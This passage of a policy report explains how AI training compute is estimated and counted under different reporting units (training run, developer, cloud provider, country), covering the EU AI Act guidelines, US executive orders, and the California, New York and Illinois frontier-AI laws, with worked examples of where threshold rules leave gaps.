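# Reporting units for AI training compute: country, cloud provider or training run

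## What is training compute, and what does the choice of reporting unit decide?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments have begun using it to decide which models and companies to scrutinize. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company behind such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

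A threshold like these needs a reporting unit, which defines the operations that are counted together. The unit can be a single training run, a developer (the organisation that trains the model), a compute provider (a company that rents out computing power, usually called a cloud provider) or a country. The same operations can exceed a threshold under one unit and fall short of it under another, so the choice of unit determines who has to file a report and how a company could arrange its work to avoid ever filing one.

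### Operations, rates and chips

Developers train large models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads. Training consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of compute used is measured in FLOP, while FLOP/s measures how many operations hardware can do per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

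*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia accelerator that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a single A100 would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is why developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

A chip's peak rate depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses for each number. The Nvidia H100, a common reference chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers, but an asterisk marks this as the rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Training a large language model normally involves no such skipping, so the "dense" rate, half as high, is the one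 to use. The H100's dense rate for 8-bit numbers is also 1,979 trillion, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses this 8-bit rate to express many different chips as a number of "H100 equivalents".

US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which builds the bit length into the measure. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), in the text of February 2025:

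TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. The rule uses the dense rate and, if a chip handles several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP. The choice of bit length hardly matters for an H100, because 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800. That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800 at which the February 2025 text required a licence, with some exceptions, for export to any country. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. It measures speed, so an official can't calculate a training run's compute from it without also knowing how long the chips ran, at what bit length and at what share of their peak speed.

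### Two ways to estimate a run

One estimate starts from the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer holds a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token. That costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Hence the usual approximation:

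training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Some transformers send each token through only part of the network, and for those the formula uses the number of parameters active per token instead of the total.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

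training compute ≈ chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and because large runs crash and restart. CoreWeave's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results* describes 35 to 45% as common. CoreWeave rents out accelerators, so it has an interest in making the ordinary result look poor, but 40% is a reasonable working figure.

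At 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 396 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 chips. Across CoreWeave's range of utilisation, that number varies from about 29,000 to about 37,000. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers at the same 40% utilisation would need only about 16,000, because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast and each operation counts as one FLOP whatever its bit length. Mistakenly using the sparse 16-bit rate from the product page would also give about 16,000 chips, half the number the run needs.

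The two formulas can give different results even when both sets of inputs are right. To save memory, developers often have the chips calculate some intermediate results twice. The hardware-based count includes these repeats, while the formula based on parameters leaves them out. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists, and argue that the details are not critical while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is fair for following the general trend, but the details matter more to a developer whose run is within a few tens of per cent of a legal threshold. For such a run, it also matters which operations the law counts.

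### Capacity and use

The hardware formula gives the capacity of a set of chips over a period if you assume full utilisation, and the compute a training run used if you enter that run's utilisation and hours. Much of the confusion about compute reporting comes from comparing capacity with use.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the capacity a customer rents as a "compute budget", which is the cluster's computing power multiplied by the time the customer has access to it. The customer may use the budget for a single large run, several small ones or answering users' queries, or leave part of it idle. The budget is therefore an upper limit on the size of any one run within it.

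Actual training compute can be far below the limit set by the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies xAI's Colossus as the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. If each chip performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, the machine could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An official who knew only the number of chips and the power requirement could not tell whether the machine had been used that year to train one enormous model, twenty-five models of 10^26 FLOP each, or none at all.

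Executive Order 14110 set both kinds of threshold. It told companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal networking. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach that capacity at theoretical peak. The 32,500 chips in the worked example have a combined peak of only 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster, even though the chips could train a model above the 10^26 threshold in 90 days. Heim and colleagues note that the cluster threshold was too high to cover every system able to train a frontier model.

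Providers and countries usually report capacity, because they know which chips are in their buildings or on their territory but much less about how each customer used them. Developers usually report use, because they know what they trained. The two kinds of report often cover the same machines under different names. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic depend on. A register of chips by owner would therefore list almost none under two of the most important developers.

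### Why regulators count operations at all

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, and the number of operations used to train it is a very indirect measure of that. But developers can estimate this number early and at little expense. They plan large runs in detail because the runs are expensive, so they can calculate an approximate total before training begins. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that these tests follow no common standard, so two competent evaluators may reach different answers. Outsiders can also check compute. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and can bound a customer's operations without seeing the customer's code or data.

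Training compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's prediction error falls steadily as its training compute rises. Lower error tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler set out this reasoning but concede that each step holds only loosely, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. For instance, capabilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

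Another attraction is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP spares universities and small firms, which can't afford a run that large, at least until chips get cheaper. The run worked out above uses about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $126 million at $1.80 an hour, a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. Their own figure for 10^26 operations is $70 million, which implies that they expect more operations from each chip-hour.

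The main objection is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That is an older estimate, but if the pace held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. In a 2024 critique to which Heim and Koessler reply, Sara Hooker warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete for reasons like this.

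Computation after the main training phase also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers refine a trained model with further, smaller rounds of training and teach it to use tools, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute. They say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as the main phase, but that figure is from 2024 and predates the much heavier use of reinforcement learning in later models. A developer can also get better answers from a model with modest training compute by letting it compute for longer on each question. Some specialised models need very little compute at all. MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

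Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only be an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, with the required precautions depending on what that study finds. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold. This approach works reasonably well for algorithmic improvements, which researchers can track from year to year. It works less well for computation after training, because a developer can make an existing model considerably more capable with little change to its reported training compute.

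### What a report is for

How much these weaknesses matter depends on why a government asks for the figure. There are three main purposes.

A report can trigger duties for a model. For example, once a model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, someone has to evaluate it and take responsibility for it. The reported figure therefore has to be the compute used for an identifiable model. An overestimate is harmful because it puts duties on the wrong company.

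A report can also help limit or track total computing power. The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year without an individual licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Applicants for a licence have to state the aggregate TPP of what they want to ship, according to the copy of the export rules that CustomsMobile, an unofficial site, checked in August 2026. The authorities are concerned with how much computing power one place or company accumulates, not with any particular model.

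The remaining purpose is to detect undeclared training. If a provider's records show that a customer held 40,000 accelerators for three months, and that customer has declared no large run, an official has a reason to ask questions. A capacity figure is good enough for this, and an overestimate does little harm because it leads only to an inquiry. The report has to come from someone other than the developer, who may be concealing the run.

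### One run under four units

Suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model from the estimate above, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It performs 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips rented from provider A in country X, 0.4 × 10^26 on chips rented from provider B in country Y, and the remaining 0.3 × 10^26 on its own cluster in country Z. The developer trains nothing else that year, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, whichever unit the law uses.

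| Reporting unit | Total (10^26 FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | 1.2 | Yes |
| The developer | 1.2 | Yes |
| Provider A | 0.5 | No |
| Provider B | 0.4 | No |
| The developer's own cluster | 0.3 | No |
| Country X, by location of the chips | 0.5 | No |
| Country Y, by location of the chips | 0.4 | No |
| Country Z, by location of the chips | 0.3 | No |

Only the training run and the developer's total exceed the threshold. Providers A and B could each keep perfect records, apply the threshold honestly and still have nothing to report about a model whose training compute exceeds it by a fifth. The table assigns operations to countries by where the chips are located, but provider B and the developer both have their headquarters in X, so the national totals would be different if a government counted its companies' computing abroad.

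## How does reporting by training run work, and what counts as one run?

To report by training run, a developer adds up the operations that went into one model and compares the total with a threshold. The EU's AI Act works this way for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect that day, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

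The instructions for counting compute are not in Article 51 but in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July 2025. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. Since the day and month are the same, this is probably an error for 2025 rather than a reference to a newer version.

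### Who notifies, and when

The model's provider must notify the Commission. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the EU market under its own name. If company A pays company B to train a model and A then releases it, A is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. The same duties apply to providers outside the EU. A foreign developer can avoid them by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution. Anyone who then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider.

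The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before starting pre-training, the long initial phase in which the model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the provider must keep track of actual and expected compute, even after release, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

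The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider calculated it. The provider may estimate the compute from the model's parameters or from the hardware. Every operation counts equally, whatever its bit length. The estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement.

A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it, using benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safety measures, since in its view the model still poses a systemic risk that those measures only reduce.

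These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

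Officials learn little about the model from an early notification because the model doesn't exist yet. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers can be sufficiently certain of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They recommend three notifications, whereas the Commission's guidelines require only one. The developer would send the first when it commits the chips, a more detailed one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

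The United States had a similar duty for fifteen months under Executive Order 14110. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order had no rules on which operations to count, and the government had not settled any before the order was revoked in January 2025. Some state laws now combine a compute threshold with a test of company size.

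### What "cumulative" covers

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, from the explanatory part of the Act, defines cumulative compute to include all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In particular, they must count any compute that directly contributes to changes in its parameters.

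Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count because they change the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The Commission's annex on compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name, which leaves some doubt about whether the compute used to generate the attempts counts. The natural reading is that it does, because the attempts are private training data produced by a model.

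That reading follows from the rule on synthetic (model-generated) data. If the data is private, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose models of the same size do both jobs, using two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on. Generating the 100 samples then takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 of them takes 60, so generation accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. A rule limited to parameter changes would exclude the compute used for generation.

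Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. This exclusion is reasonable for a company that collects text from the web, but odd for one that publishes synthetic data it generated itself, since publishing the data would lower its reported total. The guidelines make no exception for this case.

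Distillation raises a bigger problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. The student's provider can leave out the compute that trained the teacher, although it must count the operations the teacher performs to generate private data for the student. For example, the trillion-parameter model from the previous section took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If it generates one trillion tokens for a student, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 100-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens takes another 6 × 10^24. The student's cumulative total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold even though its teacher's training compute was twelve times that threshold.

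If the teacher model is on the EU market, its provider would still have to notify the Commission of it. The Commission counts a model that a company uses only internally as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. This might cover an unreleased teacher, but the guidelines don't discuss the case.

The Commission lets providers leave out several other kinds of work:

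- tests and evaluations that don't improve the model
- training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning
- repeated calculations that only save memory
- experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something

Excluding repeated calculations can lower the reported total by a quarter. If the chips redo the whole forward pass (the two operations per parameter that produce a prediction), they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. For a model with a reportable total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips would then have performed 10^25.

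A "run" can last for years under these rules. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and everything the same provider does to the model afterwards as part of its development. If a provider releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 of further training each month, the model crosses the threshold in the fifth month. This goes beyond the recital, which mentions only work before deployment. Without such a rule, a provider could stay under the threshold by releasing a model early and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

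### When another company modifies the model

A different rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model, for instance by downloading its parameters and training it further. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations on a larger model.

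The company often doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it can't reasonably find out or estimate the figure, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The lower figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The Commission's consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison of the two texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

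A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the company must also meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to qualify.

The one-third rule leaves a gap for models just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the other company doesn't become the provider, and the developer has no duty to count training that someone else did independently. If both apply the guidelines mechanically, neither notifies the Commission, although the developer would have had to if it had done the extra training itself. The same can happen with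 any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because an addition of less than a third can then cross the threshold.

If the other company had added 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become the provider, and its total would have been 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, a provider that starts from existing parameters or merges several models must count the compute used to produce those parameters or models in its total.

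### The dispute over discarded work

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* proposes a narrower count. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its recommendations come from companies that have to file the reports. The brief would count the operations that trained the final model "end-to-end", meaning as one connected system. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the combination further, the compute for all of them counts. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that are never trained together count as two models, each with its own total.

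The Forum would leave out repeated calculations because they save memory without making the model more capable. It would also leave out discarded versions, or branches, reasoning that information from them is not explicitly part of the final model. When a developer makes several variants of one pre-trained model, the Forum would have it report only the best variant in each period of, say, six months, because assessing every variant would cost a lot and reveal little.

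A competing proposal from 2025 would by default have developers count all the compute of the project that produced a model, including discarded branches. Its supporters argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work from regulators. Under those exclusions, a developer can leave a compute-heavy experiment out of the total by describing it as discarded.

This first principle comes with six others. Developers would exclude the compute behind existing open resources, such as published models, so that a small company wouldn't have to report a total it can't check. They would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, since otherwise a developer close to the threshold could stay under it by doing less safety work. That exclusion will be hard to apply, because the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful. Developers could use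 reasonable estimates but would have to itemise them. Regulators would set independent thresholds for compute and for cost, and would regularly update both the thresholds and the accounting standards.

The choice of rule matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on a branch it discards.

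| Counting rule | What it includes | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 0.80 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 0.90 | No |
| European Commission | The above and private synthetic data | 1.05 | Yes |
| Whole project | The above and the discarded branch | 1.25 | Yes |

The Forum's total depends partly on interpretation because its brief has no rule on synthetic data. A developer who counted generating the data as part of training would get 1.05 instead of 0.90. Under the Commission's rules, the developer could lower the total from 1.05 to 0.90 by publishing the data.

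Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because research on scaling laws concerns that phase, and because developers would otherwise have to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning. Heim has since joined Erben and colleagues in recommending a broader count that includes everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model and allows exclusions only under clear criteria. They also warn that any definition encourages developers to design their training around it.

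The error the Commission permits is larger than most of these differences. A developer whose true total was 1.05 × 10^25 could honestly estimate 0.90 × 10^25, which is well within the 30% margin, and not notify. The choice of rule still matters because an exclusion always lowers the total, while estimation errors can go either way.

The example probably understates how much work a developer discards. Denain and Wu wrote about this for Epoch AI after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares. They describe the final training run as the last step of a long and expensive search, in which the developer first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. If the whole project took five times as much compute as the final run, a final run of just over 2 × 10^24 FLOP would put the project above the European threshold.

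The Forum's reason for leaving out discarded branches is weak, because what researchers learn from a failed branch can improve the final model even if none of the branch's parameters survive. A better reason is that the evidence linking compute to capability concerns the operations that trained a model, while a total that includes every experiment measures how much compute the research used. The same experiments may also serve several models, and there is no obvious rule for dividing their compute among them. The Commission's middle position is therefore the most sensible for a threshold that applies to one model. Itemised reports would improve it, because officials could see what a developer had left out and recalculate the total under another rule.

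### Reinforcement learning and computation after release

Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute in 2024, and at that level it hardly mattered whether a developer counted it. For the model in the example, 1% would be 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The model's reinforcement learning takes 12.5% as much compute as pre-training, and at 25% the model would reach the threshold without any synthetic data. A developer can decide on this extra training long after pre-training ends, so its initial estimate may no longer hold.

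Nobody outside the companies knows how far the balance has shifted across the industry. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that, among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

More reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* questions whether operations from every phase should count equally, as they do in a simple sum. If training after the main phase continues to yield more capability per operation as developers scale it up, a future model could stay far below today's thresholds and still be much more capable than the models they were meant to catch. A regulator could give these later operations more weight, but the weights would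 depend on experiments done mostly inside the companies and would soon be out of date.

The compute a model uses to answer its users doesn't count toward the total, even though longer computation on each question can make the same model more capable. Generating a token takes the same operations whether a developer uses it as synthetic data or sends it to a customer, but under the Commission's rules only the synthetic data counts. The guidelines don't settle whether a company must count the compute behind its model's conversations with users if it later trains on them. That compute could be very large, since a model with 100 billion parameters that generates a trillion tokens a day performs 2 × 10^23 FLOP daily and reaches 10^25 in 50 days.

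The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The argument for raising the threshold is mainly that it will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues proposed 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models. But better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning all let developers reach a given capability with less reported compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude every version of the example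 above. The Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use, but it would have to find the model without a notification.

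## Would the developer be a better unit than the single run?

Many disputes about reporting by run concern where one model ends and the next begins. A frontier developer (one that trains the most advanced models) makes several variants from the same base, uses one model to produce training data for another, and uses models internally before releasing them. If a law applied to the company as a whole, officials would have to settle fewer of these questions before knowing whom to oversee.

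*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), also the source of the proposal to count all of a project's compute, briefly suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead. Its reason is that two models that differ by a little fine-tuning will often, but not always, behave alike, and it may be impractical to put both through the same requirements. The paper doesn't work out how to regulate at either level.

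The Chinese company DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling R1, a more powerful model of its own. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute that trained R1. A company total would include both models, so nobody would have to decide how much of R1's training belongs to V3.

A company's total can also exceed a threshold that none of its runs reaches. If a developer trains three models in a year with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, its total is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but a rule that covers single runs of at least 10^26 FLOP doesn't apply to it.

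### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a much fuller case. They call their approach "entity-based" because whether the law covers a company depends on a characteristic of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan rely partly on the familiar complaint that training compute is a poor guide to capability. Their example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly fell short of the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that same month. The problem could grow, they add, if a developer used a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient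 design, then trained a successor that stayed below it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor inherits its predecessor's status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed half the ideas.

Their argument is stronger when the danger comes from something other than a single model. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows something about it. Separate reports on the two models might look reassuring, even though the company could connect them internally in an afternoon, without releasing anything.

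Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law often regulates the bank itself. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

Under their scheme, a developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new combination of old ones.

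Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At the earlier estimate of $126 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would pay for nearly eight such runs, so a company could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP without meeting the trigger. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention alternatives such as counting only spending on compute. They also describe a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the developer's wider activities under the law, and say this could be a sensible intermediate step.

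### What California, New York and Illinois require

California, New York and Illinois have adopted something close to that hybrid. The texts are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

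All three use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, directly or through intermediaries.

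Affiliates' revenue counts toward a developer's total, but none of the laws adds up compute across a company's models. The developer with three models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore not a frontier developer in any of these states, however high its revenue.

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, for example a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A large frontier developer must do considerably more:

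- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each model's report
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months

The last of these comes closest to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, because it covers models that the company hasn't released. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how much they require beyond what they have in common.

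| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; risk framework from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
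| Disclosure statement by large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes, yearly from 1 January 2028 |

California's starting date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird, and New York's comes from the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same alert reports that New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois adopted its law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

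The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois identify the company and its owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the past five years. New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and large developers together pay for running the scheme. Illinois has a similar ban and charges a fee.

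The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on risk frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

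None of these laws lists training compute among the facts a developer must disclose. Compute determines whether the law applies, but the developer calculates the figure itself, and the state may never see it. New York and Illinois could ask for it, because their agencies decide what else goes into the disclosure statement. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

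### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal action has not displaced any of the three laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws that conflict with them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts to override state laws so far is a statute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation as of 2 December 2026.

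Two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would apply only to developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state rules stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the bill passes in that form, whether Illinois's audits survive could depend on whether someone judges them more protective than the federal rule.

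A Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Democrats won both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that it is still unclear what form any federal effort would take and that the states may move faster.

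### Slowing a company down

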